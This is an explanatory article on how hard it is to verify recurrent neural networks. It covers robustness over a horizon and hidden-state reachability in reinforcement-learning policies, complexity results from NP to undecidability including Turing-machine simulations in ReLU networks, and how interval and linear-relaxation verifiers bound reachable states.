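# The computational complexity of verifying recurrent neural networks, and the approximate #RNN-Verification problem

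## What does it mean to verify a recurrent network?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a network's output meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated set, whereas testing checks only some of those inputs. The techniques come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. They apply to neural networks because, as Bollig (2026) explains in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a network follows a precise sequence of instructions, even though training rather than a programmer produced it.

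Most existing verification tools handle feedforward networks, which turn one input vector into one output vector and retain nothing. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) lists language processing, speech recognition and trajectory prediction as applications of RNNs. Engineers also use them to control agents that see only part of their surroundings. The hidden state makes RNNs useful for such work but hard to verify. The output depends on all earlier inputs as well as the current one, so a proof has to cover every hidden state that the network can reach.

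### How a recurrent network computes

A feedforward layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies an activation function to each entry of the result. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Others, such as the sigmoid and tanh, map any number into a bounded interval. A feedforward network is a stack of these layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input.

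The simplest recurrent network, which researchers call "vanilla", adds one term. At step t it computes

h_t = σ(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)

where x_t is the new input, h_{t-1} the hidden state from the step before, W_x and W_h two weight matrices, b a bias vector and σ the activation function. The output is a linear function of the hidden state, y_t = W_y h_t + b_y. The weights stay the same at every step and only the hidden state changes. Delete the term W_h h_{t-1} and a feedforward network remains, which responds to a given x_t in the same way whatever preceded it. Gated variants such as the long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) add learned multipliers that control how much of the old state survives each step. They too compute a new state from the old state and the new input, so the shorthand h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t) covers them all.

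Bollig suggests viewing an RNN as an automaton, a machine that moves from state to state as it reads symbols, but with infinitely many states. An engineer can verify a traffic-light controller with twelve states by checking each one. An RNN cannot be checked this way if its hidden state consists of even four real numbers, because they can take infinitely many values. On a computer that stores each number in 32 bits, the four numbers still have 2^128 possible combinations, too many to check.

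### From a requirement to the sign of one number

People can state narrow requirements for a network mathematically, such as that small changes to an image don't change its classification, or that a loan decision doesn't depend on gender. Nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and Bollig remarks that anyone who could would probably not need the network.

Verifiers usually reduce such a requirement to the sign of a single number. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) append a linear layer so that the final output is a margin, y_T = cᵀh_T + b_y, which is positive exactly when the requirement holds. Suppose a robot's network scores two actions, left and right, and the robot always takes the one with the higher score. If right leads into a wall, the margin is the score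 of left minus the score of right. A tie gives a margin of zero, which counts as a violation.

With more than two actions, the margin is the highest score among the permitted actions minus the score of the forbidden one. A linear layer cannot compute that maximum, but a few ReLU neurons can. Bollig gives a three-neuron network for it, based on the identity max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. The extended network is still a neural network, so a method that can determine the sign of a network's output can check the requirement.

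### Robustness over a horizon

Most work on RNN verification concerns robustness, the stability of the output when the inputs change a little. Fix a nominal input sequence of length T, the horizon, and let every entry of every input move by up to ε in either direction. Each input x_t then ranges over a box X_t. Boxes of this kind are also the format of VNN-COMP, the field's competition for verification tools, as Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, point out. From a single initial state h_0, the reachable hidden states follow step by step:

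H_0 = {h_0}, and H_t = { f(h, x) : h in H_{t-1}, x in X_t }.

Marzari and Marchesini define the network as robust if every state in H_T produces an output y > 0. Equivalently, the smallest such output must be positive.

The paper's appendix works through a small example. The network has one hidden neuron with ReLU activation, all weights equal 1, and h_0 = 0. The nominal sequence is (1, 2) and ε = 1, so x_1 lies in [0, 2] and x_2 in [1, 3]. After the first step, h_1 = ReLU(0 + x_1), which lies in [0, 2]. After the second, h_2 = ReLU(h_1 + x_2). The sum lies between 0 + 1 and 2 + 3, so h_2 lies in [1, 5]. The output equals h_2, so it never falls below 1 and the network is robust.

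Because h_1 cannot be negative, the output is at least x_2, whose lowest value is 2 − ε, so the network is robust at every radius ε below 2. At ε = 2, the input sequence (0, 0) becomes admissible and gives an output of exactly 0, which violates robustness. Anyone can check this counterexample by running the network. The intervals in this toy case are exact, since every number in [1, 5] is the output of some admissible sequence, but with several neurons, intervals generally include states that no input sequence produces.

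### The same observation after different histories

Robustness analysis covers input sequences close to one known sequence. But when an agent acts in the world, the sequence of inputs it has received so far may be unknown and may differ from any nominal sequence at every step.

Marzari and Marchesini study policies from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. A policy is the rule that maps what the agent has seen to its next action. An agent that sees everything relevant about its environment can act on the current observation alone. When it sees only part of the environment, it also relies on the hidden state, a compressed record of its past observations and actions.

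One test environment is a grid with obstacles in about a fifth of its cells. The agent starts in the top left corner and heads for a goal in the bottom right. It moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, and sees only the cells next to its own. An agent in a cell with an obstacle on its right may have arrived from above or from the left, directly or after a long detour. The observation is the same each time, but the hidden state differs, and the action depends on both. The policy may therefore move down after one history and right, into the obstacle, after another. A test run that reaches the cell by the usual route doesn't show what the policy would do after arriving by a different one.

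So Marzari and Marchesini fix the observation o and let the hidden state vary. A hidden state is feasible if some real history of the trained policy can produce it. The feasible states form a set H* inside the full state space H, and the verification question becomes:

violation ⟺ there is an h in H* with f(h, o) ≤ 0.

Here f stands for the network together with its margin layer, so f(h, o) is a single number, whereas in the update formula f gave the next hidden state. H is typically a box, and many of its points are combinations of neuron values that no history produces. The restriction to H* matters because a forbidden action at such a point is a false alarm.

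The contents of H* depend on both the environment and the network. A deterministic policy that always starts in the same cell of an unchanging grid follows a single path, so one simulation is enough to verify it. H* grows when something varies, such as when the agent's moves sometimes fail or its sensors are noisy. If chance can replace any move with any other, there are up to 4^T action sequences of length T, or about a trillion for T = 20.

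The published definition lists f, H and o as the input to the problem but leaves out the environment. These three items do not determine the answer, because the same policy can have different sets H* in different environments. One fix, which the paper does not include, is to add a description of H* to the input. This could be a model of the environment, from which H* follows, or a procedure that tests whether a given hidden state is in H*. The difficulty of the problem then depends partly on which description is used.

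### Classes of difficulty

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input, which for a network includes its neurons and the digits of its weights. The class P contains the yes/no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. An algorithm that takes 2^n steps soon becomes impractical as n grows. At n = 100, a machine performing a billion billion steps per second would need about 40,000 years.

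The standard example of a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm is 3-SAT. Its input is a logical formula built from clauses. Each clause joins three variables or negated variables by "or" (∨), and "and" (∧) joins the clauses. The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. Bollig uses this one, in which ¬ means "not":

(X1 ∨ X2 ∨ X3) ∧ (¬X1 ∨ X2 ∨ ¬X3) ∧ (¬X2 ∨ X3 ∨ X4)

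Setting X2 and X3 to true and the other two variables to false satisfies it. With four variables, one can try all 16 assignments, but n variables have 2^n possible assignments.

3-SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the certificate is a satisfying assignment, which is quick to check however long it took to find. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time translation, or reduction, can turn any instance of any problem in NP into a 3-SAT formula with the same answer. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Reductions are also the main tool for proving new problems hard, because a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT to a new problem shows that the new problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT.

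Bollig's notes give such a translation for ReLU networks. If each input is 1 for true or 0 for false, then 1 − ReLU(1 − r1 − r2 − r3) is 1 when at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it computes the truth value of a clause. A negated variable is written as 1 − r instead of r. Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 need separate treatment. Two ReLU neurons can compute ½ − |r − ½|, which is zero when r is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

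Bollig's notes give the network several outputs, but a small extension of them needs only one margin. This margin is the number of clauses minus the sum of the clause values, plus ½ − |r − ½| for each variable r. For inputs between 0 and 1, it is never negative, and it equals zero exactly at the satisfying assignments. The formula is therefore satisfiable if and only if some input makes the margin ≤ 0, which encodes a violation, so a verifier that always found violations quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

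The class coNP consists of decision problems whose "no" answers have short certificates, as "yes" answers do in NP. "Is this formula false under every assignment?" belongs to coNP, since one satisfying assignment refutes the claim. Checking that a feedforward ReLU network behaves correctly on a whole box of inputs is also in coNP, since a single bad input refutes the claim. No known type of short proof confirms this claim for every network for which it is true. Bollig's notes establish that, for ReLU networks, requirements of the form "there is an input such that" are NP-complete to decide and their negations are coNP-complete.

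PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with an amount of memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. One such problem turns a 3-SAT formula into a game. Two players take turns setting X1, X2, X3 and so on, the first trying to make the formula true and the second trying to make it false. In Bollig's formula, the first player wins by making X1 false and X3 true, whatever the opponent does. Deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete for formulas of any length. A computer can explore one line of play at a time and reuse its memory, but a winning strategy has to answer every possible sequence of opposing moves, and nobody knows how to write one down briefly in general.

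NEXP is the exponential counterpart of NP. Its certificates may be exponentially long, and checking them may take exponential time. Such problems arise when a short input describes a very large object. For example, a small circuit can generate any requested clause of a formula with 2^n clauses, and deciding whether that formula is satisfiable is NEXP-complete. A recurrent network's horizon, the number of steps it runs, can have the same effect, since 1,000,000 takes seven digits to write and a million steps to run. Bournez and colleagues prove that for a network applied repeatedly to its own output, the complexity of verification rises from NP to NEXP and then to undecidability as the limit on the number of steps loosens.

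A problem is undecidable if no algorithm, however slow, answers every instance correctly. Gödel, Turing and Church showed in the 1930s that such problems exist (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Computability and Complexity*, 2004). 3-SAT is decidable because an algorithm can check all of the finitely many assignments. A problem can be undecidable only if the search for an answer may never end, as when asking whether a given program ever halts, or whether any input string, of any length, makes a given RNN output "yes".

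The last class, #P, contains the problems of counting the solutions to NP questions, rather than deciding whether one exists. #3-SAT, for instance, is the problem of counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. In Bollig's example, each clause excludes two of the 16 assignments and no two clauses exclude the same one, so the count is ten. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because a formula is satisfiable exactly when its count is above zero. For a recurrent policy, the corresponding quantity is how much of the hidden state space leads to a violation.

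### What a hardness result rules out

Hardness results concern the worst case. If a problem is NP-complete, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance unless P = NP, but some algorithm may still solve nearly all the instances that arise in practice. Existing SAT solvers, for example, handle formulas with tens of thousands of variables and millions of symbols. The networks in the reduction from 3-SAT have weights chosen to encode a formula, so the proof does not show how hard trained networks are to verify. Worst cases are still worth studying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* reports the common observation that worst-case complexity is often a more reliable measure of difficulty than average-case complexity, unless one makes fairly specific assumptions about the instances.

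Most of these results also matter only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes that he believes P ≠ NP and that he will not live to see a proof "by man or machine". He adds that P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that solvers could work well on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP. If P ≠ NP, then PSPACE-complete and #P-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms either, since any such algorithm could be used to solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. NEXP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithms whether or not P = NP, because the time hierarchy theorem proves that NEXP is strictly larger than NP. Undecidability results don't depend on P ≠ NP either.

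## How hard is it to decide whether a bad hidden state can be reached?

The answer depends mostly on how long the network runs. The simplest case is a single pass.

### A single pass

In 2017, Katz and colleagues published the verification tool Reluplex and a proof that verifying a single pass through a ReLU network is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, see no reason to doubt the result, but they found and repaired flaws in both halves of the proof. Their version of the problem is to decide, given a network and linear inequalities on its inputs and outputs, whether some permitted input produces an output that satisfies the output inequalities. If the output inequality is "margin ≤ 0", this is the search for a violation. The problem also covers one decision of a recurrent ReLU policy if we fix the observation o and treat the hidden state h as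 the network's input, ranging over the whole box H.

Katz and colleagues argue that the problem is in NP by guessing a violating input and running the network on it. But a certificate has to be short, and their 2017 proof doesn't limit how many digits the violating input might need. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU neuron is active, so that it passes its sum through unchanged, or inactive, so that it outputs zero. Once these choices are fixed, every neuron is linear and the question becomes a linear program, a search for a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities. Linear programs take polynomial time to solve, so one bit per neuron is a sufficient certificate. This also gives the missing limit on digits, because a linear program with rational coefficients that has a solution always has one of polynomial length.

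This proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLU neurons. A network with k ReLU neurons has 2^k activation patterns, and a verifier can decide the problem by solving one linear program for each. That means 1,024 programs for ten neurons and about 10^90 for 300. If k stays below a fixed bound, the problem can be solved in polynomial time however many inputs the network has.

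The other half of the proof is the reduction from 3-SAT, which has to exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues computed ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a small ε and accepted x if the result lay between 0 and ε. They meant this test to admit only values within ε of 0 or 1, but every x between 0 and 1 passes it. For example, both terms are zero at x = ½. The reduction therefore fails, because if every variable is ½, the three literals of each clause sum to 3/2, every clause counts as true, and every formula appears satisfiable. Sälzer and Lange replace the test with |x − ½| − ½, the same term as in Bollig's version of the reduction but with the sign reversed. Katz and colleagues repaired this half differently in a longer version of their paper, but left the first flaw in place.

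The problem is hard even for simple networks. The single-margin version of the 3-SAT reduction needs only one hidden layer, with two ReLU neurons for each variable and one for each clause, so a formula with four variables and three clauses needs 11 neurons. Sälzer and Lange also prove that the problem remains NP-hard when every weight and bias is one of three numbers, −c, 0 or d, for any positive rational c and d.

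### Adding time

A recurrent network that runs for T steps computes the same function as a feedforward network made of T copies of it. One can write out this unrolled network if T is modest, and the certificate is then one bit per neuron per step. If T is a billion, it is too large to write out, even if the recurrent network is tiny.

Bournez and colleagues isolate the effect of time by holding the width fixed. Their network N maps the cube [0,1]⁴ to itself and may have many layers, but each hidden layer has at most four neurons. It receives no input after the starting state x_0, and computes x_1 = N(x_0), x_2 = N(x_1) and so on. Given a box of possible starting states and a box of bad states, the problem is to decide whether some start leads to a bad state within T steps. This is NP-complete if T is written in unary, NEXP-complete if T is written in binary, and undecidable if there is no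 limit on the number of steps.

How the horizon T is written matters because complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input. In unary, a horizon of 1,000,000 takes a million symbols, so a polynomial-time algorithm has time to run the network for all million steps. In binary, it takes only 20 bits, and an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in those 20 bits has to reach its answer without running the network to the end.

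For a policy with episodes of 20 or 200 steps, the unary result is the relevant one. The problem is then about as hard as verifying a feedforward network 20 or 200 times as deep. The binary result rules out any general method for predicting a network's behaviour over very long horizons in much less time than it takes to run the network.

### A computer inside four numbers

In the proof, the network simulates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that can run any algorithm. The machine has a tape divided into cells, each containing 0 or 1, and a head over one cell. At each step it reads the symbol under the head and looks up the rule for that symbol and its current internal state. The rule specifies what to write, whether to move one cell left or right, and which state to enter next.

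Bournez and colleagues store half a tape in a single real number, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. The word 10 becomes the digits 3 and 1, so it is stored as 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. To remove the first symbol, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts the first digit, which gives 4 × 13/16 − 3 = 1/4, the encoding of the remaining word, 0. To put a digit d in front of a word stored as x, the network computes (x + d)/4.

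Two such numbers describe the whole tape. One encodes the part to the left of the head, read outwards from the head, and the other encodes the rest. Suppose the left part is 0, stored as 1/4, and the right part is 10, stored as 13/16. The machine reads the 1, overwrites it with 0 and moves right. The right part loses its first symbol and becomes 1/4. The left part gains the new symbol and becomes (1/4 + 1)/4 = 5/16, which encodes 00. In the network, a few extra digits at the front of the second number record the machine's internal state, and the third coordinate is scratch space.

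The network also has to find out what the first digit is, and here the choice of base 4 matters. ReLU networks compute continuous functions, which cannot jump. In ordinary binary, the first digit changes from 0 to 1 abruptly at ½, and 0.0111… and 0.1000… are even the same number. With base-4 digits 1 and 3, a number that starts with 1 lies between ¼ and ½ and a number that starts with 3 lies between ¾ and 1. The gap leaves room for a ramp, and the function

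1 + 8·ReLU(x − ½) − 8·ReLU(x − ¾)

equals 1 on the lower interval and 3 on the upper one.

### Why the fourth coordinate is needed

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag introduced this kind of encoding in 1991 and used it to prove that recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines. According to *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017), a later version with 886 hidden units simulates any Turing machine, one machine step per network step. Its activation function clips each value to the range from 0 to 1.

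When the machine's input is encoded in the starting state, the older proofs apply only to starting states that are valid encodings. A verification problem covers every starting state in a box, and almost none of them are valid encodings. For instance, 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4, and neither 0 nor 2 is an allowed digit in the encoding. The simulation is unconstrained from such a state and might enter the bad region. The verifier would then report a violation even though the machine never accepts.

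Adding a few continuous layers in front cannot convert every point in the box to a valid encoding without sending them all to the same one. A continuous function maps a box to a connected set, and the only connected sets of valid encodings are single points.

So Bournez and colleagues detect invalid starts instead of correcting them. Before each simulated step, the network computes

err(4x) = ReLU(1 − 4x) + ReLU(½ − |4x − 5/2|)

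for each half of the tape. This is zero if the leading digit is 1 or 3 and positive otherwise. The network makes a similar check on the digits for the internal state. The fourth coordinate starts at zero and always keeps the largest error so far. For x = 1/8 the error is ½, so the fourth coordinate rises to ½ at the first step and never falls again. Since the bad region requires it to be zero, that start can no longer count as a violation. No finite ReLU network could check infinitely many digits at once, but the machine's own shifts bring each digit to the front before the machine reads it. Digits that the machine never reads don't affect the answer.

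A violation then exists exactly when the machine accepts some tape within the time limit. In the unary case, the machine reads its tape as a truth assignment and checks it against a 3-SAT formula. In the binary case, it does the same for an exponentially long formula that a small circuit generates clause by clause. With no time limit, the question is whether a machine ever halts. The flag matters when the starting state is unknown, so the unbounded case could do without it, since one of the paper's proofs starts from a single valid encoding.

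An unknown start also explains why the binary case is NEXP-complete. If the start is fixed, running the network for T steps settles the question, so the problem is in EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time without guessing. If the start is free, its digits can serve as a guess, and a machine that runs for 2^n steps can read up to 2^n of them. A single real number can therefore hold a certificate of exponential length.

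Verification may be hard even for narrower networks. In their survey of known results, Bournez and colleagues report that it takes polynomial time at width 1 and is NP-complete at width 3, while the complexity at width 2 is unknown.

### Networks that read an input at every step

Most recurrent networks start from a known hidden state and receive a new input at each step, so the unknown is the sequence of inputs. Bollig's notes prove that this version is undecidable too. No algorithm can always decide whether some string, of any length, drives the output of a ReLU network that reads letters from a finite alphabet to a chosen threshold. In place of Turing machines, the proof uses probabilistic automata, which have finitely many states and move between them at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter read.

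The hidden state of the network stores the probability of being in each state of the automaton. Bollig first splits the states so that only one letter leads into each of them. The update is then

h_t = ReLU(P h_{t-1} + C x_t − 1)

where P contains the transition probabilities for all letters together. The term C x_t adds 1 to those neurons whose states belong to the current letter, which cancels the −1. All other neurons receive a sum of at most zero, and ReLU sets them to zero. The notes assert that this works for every h with entries between 0 and 1, which is not quite right: if all entries are 1, the sums can exceed 1 and the wrong neurons stay on. But the update is correct whenever the entries of h sum to 1, and the network only ever reaches vectors of this kind.

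An automaton with two states can store a binary fraction as p, the probability of being in the second state. Suppose that reading a bit u changes p to (p + u)/2. Starting from zero, the bits 1, 1, 1 give ½, ¾ and 7/8, so p records the whole string. Storing strings this way links the automata to a puzzle that Emil Post proved undecidable. The player has several types of tile, each with one string of bits on top and another below, and may use each type as often as needed. The player must lay tiles in a row so that the top and bottom strings are identical. If tile a has 1 above 11 and tile b has 11 above 1, the row ab works, because both strings are 111.

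Two automata can read the row of tiles together, one storing the top string as a fraction p_1 and the other storing the bottom string as a fraction p_2. A preliminary step makes every string start with 1, so that different strings give different fractions. Bollig combines the two automata into one that accepts with probability ½(p_1 + 1 − p_2), which is ½ exactly when the strings match. If the margin is the distance of this probability from ½, a violation is a solution to the puzzle.

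If a recurrent policy's episodes can last indefinitely and its observations can come in any order, no algorithm can always decide whether a violating hidden state can be reached. If episodes last at most T steps, a sequence of observations that leads to such a state is a certificate that it can be reached. For a ReLU policy with a finite set of observations, the problem is therefore in NP when T is written in unary.

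Language models raise similar problems. Chen and colleagues study single-layer ReLU networks that read a text token by token and assign a probability to each possible next token, including an end marker. The probability of a string is the product of these predictions. A network is consistent if the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1, and Chen and colleagues prove that consistency is undecidable. In their example, the probability of ending the string after t tokens is 1/(1 + e^{2(t+1)}), which shrinks so fast that finite strings receive less than 15% of the total. The network also simulates a Turing machine. If the machine halts, it starts a counter that eventually makes ending the string almost certain, so the network is consistent exactly when the machine halts.

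It is also undecidable whether two such networks assign the same probabilities, and finding the most probable string is undecidable too. For a consistent network, the most probable string can be found, but its length can exceed every computable bound. If the string is limited to polynomial length, the problem becomes NP-complete. It is also APX-hard, so unless P = NP, there is some constant factor within which no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best probability.

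### Rough answers and smooth activations

Bournez and colleagues state that estimating the smallest margin over all starting states and steps is no easier than deciding whether a bad state can be reached. For outputs between 0 and 1, estimating this margin to within a fixed additive error below ¼ is NP-hard, NEXP-hard or undecidable, again depending on how T is given. Their idea is that the margin should be 0 if the machine accepts and some constant if it doesn't, so even a rough estimate would be enough to tell the two cases apart.

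However, the paper asserts this constant gap without fully proving it. The flag is positive for an invalid start, but it can be very small. If x exceeds ½ by 10⁻⁹, its leading digit is forbidden, yet the error is only 4 × 10⁻⁹. A rough estimate cannot distinguish such a start from a real violation.

In the unary case, a short argument that is not in the paper closes the gap. Let v be the larger of the unrolled network's final flag and the distance between its final state digits and the accepting ones. A violation means v = 0. If there is no violation, the smallest value of v occurs at a corner of one of the regions where the unrolled network is linear. The limit on digits from linear programming applies at that corner, so v is at least 2^(−p), where p is polynomial in the size of the input. Adding p steps that each replace v by min(1, 2v) therefore keeps v at 0 for a violation and raises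 it to 1 on every input if there is no violation.

With no time limit, starting from a single valid encoding avoids the problem. The flag then stays at zero, and the digits for the internal state differ by a clear margin depending on whether the machine has halted. The same approach with T in binary shows that estimation is EXPTIME-hard, which rules out polynomial-time algorithms. Neither argument proves the NEXP-hardness that the paper states, because in that case the flag may be so small that it needs exponentially many doublings.

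LSTMs and GRUs use the sigmoid and tanh functions, which involve exponentials, and it isn't known whether exact verification is decidable in general for networks that use such functions. Bollig's notes show that a general language for stating requirements on networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic activation is equivalent to the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation. Alfred Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide that theory, and the question is still open.

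Bournez and colleagues allow a tolerance δ. The verifier must answer "yes" if some output comes within δ of the bad region and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is acceptable. With this tolerance, the problem is NP-complete at width 6 for tanh, sigmoid and all other common smooth activations, both for a single pass and for a horizon written in unary. The proof approximates each ReLU layer with smooth neurons. Close to a point where its slope isn't zero, a smooth function is nearly a straight line, so a neuron that works on a very small scale can pass a number on almost unchanged. Four neurons carry the four coordinates this way, and two more approximate the ReLU. The smooth version needs the same constant gap as the estimation result, so it also depends on the doubling steps. For a horizon written in binary, the question is open because the approximation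 errors grow with every step and the required precision becomes doubly exponential.

### Finite precision

Undecidability requires numbers with unlimited digits, which computers don't have. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, enough for twelve base-4 digits, so about a dozen shifts in the same direction erase the word it originally held.

If a hidden state consists of n neurons with b bits each, there are at most 2^(nb) hidden states, and a shortest path to a bad state never visits the same one twice. So if a bad state can be reached, it can be reached within 2^(nb) steps. This makes the problem decidable even with no limit on the number of steps, but the bound is enormous, at 2^2048 for 64 neurons with 32 bits each. The shortest path can also be very long in practice. For example, 50 one-bit neurons can form a binary counter that starts at zero and reaches the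 all-ones state only after 2^50 − 1 steps, about a thousand trillion.

The search needs far less memory than time. A procedure that guesses one input after another needs to store only the current hidden state and a step counter, which take about 2,048 bits each for the 64-neuron network. Walter Savitch proved in 1970 that any such guessing procedure can be converted into an ordinary algorithm that uses at most the square of the original memory, up to a constant factor. Reachability at finite precision is therefore in PSPACE.

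The problem is also PSPACE-hard, and therefore PSPACE-complete. The proof reduces from a standard PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether a Turing machine that uses only polynomially many tape cells accepts. Neurons with values 0 and 1 record the content of each cell, the position of the head and the internal state. The new content of a cell depends only on the cell, its two neighbours and the internal state, so a small logical formula describes it. ReLU neurons can evaluate such formulas, since ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b", and 1 − a computes "not a". A few layers therefore carry out one machine step across the whole tape, and a violation occurs when the neuron for the accepting state becomes 1.

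Verification over short horizons remains NP-hard with rounding, even for a single pass, because the 3-SAT reduction uses the values 0, ½ and 1, which any computer represents exactly.

### Contractive and trained networks

The width-4 construction relies on shifts that each multiply a coordinate by 4, so two starting states that differ only in the twentieth digit are far apart after twenty shifts. The simulation has to be exact because an error of size e grows to about 4^k · e after k shifts. Some architectures prevent this growth. For example, deep equilibrium models, which apply one block repeatedly until its output settles, may limit the block so that it never increases the distance between two states. Bournez and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that reachability is no longer NEXP-complete or undecidable under this restriction.

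The conjecture concerns networks that receive no input after the start. If a network receives input at every step, exact reachability can be undecidable even when the network contracts at every step, as the tile puzzle shows. The automata in that proof replace p with (p + u)/2, so each bit halves the distance between any two values of p. A row of tiles that almost matches can leave an arbitrarily small difference between the two fractions, and no algorithm can always tell whether some row makes that difference exactly zero.

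Contraction does help if one accepts a small error in the hidden state. Suppose that each step multiplies the distance between two hidden states by at most q < 1 when both receive the same input. Two histories that share their last k inputs then lead to states at most q^k · D apart, where D is the diameter of the state space. With q = ½ and D = 1, ten shared inputs bring the states within 0.001 of each other. If inputs may come in any order, a verifier can start from h_0 and examine all sequences of up to ten inputs. Every reachable hidden state, however long its history, is then within 0.001 of one the verifier has examined. This effectively reduces an unbounded number of steps to ten, though the number of sequences still grows exponentially with k.

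Training doesn't guarantee contraction, and a network that has to retain an early observation for a long time cannot forget at this rate. The problem may also be easier when few neurons are unstable, meaning ReLU neurons that are active for some of the states under consideration and inactive for others. Only unstable neurons force a verifier to consider two cases, so a single pass with k of them needs at most 2^k linear programs. Over T steps, each neuron can be unstable T times, so the number of activation patterns can grow to 2^(kT). Bournez and colleagues list as an open question how the number of unstable neurons affects the problem's complexity.

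## How do existing verifiers handle the reachable hidden states, and where do they fail?

The hidden states that a ReLU network can reach after T steps may form exponentially many flat pieces. Some verifiers track every piece. Others replace the whole set with an over-approximation, a simpler set that is certain to contain it. If the over-approximation contains no violation, neither does the true set, but any violation it does contain may be real or may lie in the part that the verifier added.

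### A segment inside a square

Suppose one input x between 0 and 1 determines the values of two neurons, h_1 = ReLU(x) and h_2 = ReLU(1 − x). Neither x nor 1 − x is negative, so h_1 = x and h_2 = 1 − x, and the reachable states form the line segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The simplest over-approximation uses a separate interval for each neuron. Both intervals are [0, 1], so the over-approximation is the whole unit square.

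Suppose the requirement is h_1 + h_2 > 0.5. The sum is exactly 1 at every reachable state, so the violation rate over those states is zero. In the square, the requirement fails on the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), which has an area of 1/8, so the violation rate over the square is 12.5%. The states in this triangle are spurious, meaning that no input produces them. For example, (0, 0) would need x to be 0 and 1 at once.

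A verifier that has only the square should return "unknown", which is not an error. Reporting (0, 0) as a violation would be an error, and calling a network robust when it has a real violation would be a more dangerous one. A verifier is sound if its "robust" answers are always true, and complete if it also decides every case.

### Bounds that widen with every step

In a recurrent network, the verifier computes the intervals for h_t from those for h_{t-1}, so spurious states at one step produce more of them at the next. For example, suppose a network with two neurons rotates its state by 45 degrees around a fixed point at each step, with biases large enough to keep both neurons active. If the initial states form an upright square, rotation doesn't change the square's size, but the intervals have to enclose the rotated square in an upright one that is √2 times as wide. The next step rotates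 this larger square, and after 20 steps the box is 1,024 times as wide as at the start.

Linear relaxation avoids much of this loss by recording how each neuron depends on the inputs. In the first example, it keeps the formulas h_1 = x and h_2 = 1 − x and adds them to get 1, which proves the requirement. Ching-Yun Ko and colleagues applied the technique to vanilla RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs in *POPQORN* (2019). Given a trained network, a nominal input sequence and a radius ε, their method computes guaranteed bounds on the outputs.

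With ReLU, the error arises only at unstable neurons, whose input sum z has a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) enclose the ReLU between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin, and the upper line is −lu/(u − l) higher. For l = −0.04 and u = 0.09, the vertical gap between them is 0.028.

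To find a lower bound on the margin, the verifier works backwards from the output, which is a linear function of h_T. It replaces each unstable neuron with its lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. This gives a bound that is linear in h_{T-1} and x_T. Repeating the step T times leaves a linear function of all the inputs. If each input entry can change by up to ε, the minimum of this function is its value at the nominal sequence minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. The network is robust if this minimum is positive.

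The method is sound, and its cost grows only polynomially with the horizon, but the recurrent weights carry the gaps between the lines forward from step to step. If the neuron above feeds back into itself with weight 1.2 and stays active afterwards, its gap of 0.028 grows to about 1.06 over the next 20 steps. With a weight of 0.8, it would shrink to 0.0003. Every later unstable neuron adds its own gap, and wider bounds make more neurons count as unstable.

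Other activations, such as tanh and sigmoid, are harder to bound because they are curved, so two straight lines can never match them exactly over an interval. The gates of an LSTM also multiply two changing quantities, as in sigmoid(x) · tanh(y), so the verifier has to bound a curved surface. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) presents DeepPrism, a verifier that bounds these products more tightly.

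When the bounds are too loose, Lin and Hong's tool reduces the error by picking an unstable neuron that strongly influences the output and considering z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 separately, which removes the gap at that neuron. In their illustration, the correct label's score is at least 0.18 and a rival's is at most 0.21, so the bounds don't prove that the correct label scores higher. After one split, these bounds become 0.23 and 0.19 in one case and 0.27 and 0.17 in the other, which proves that the correct label scores higher in both.

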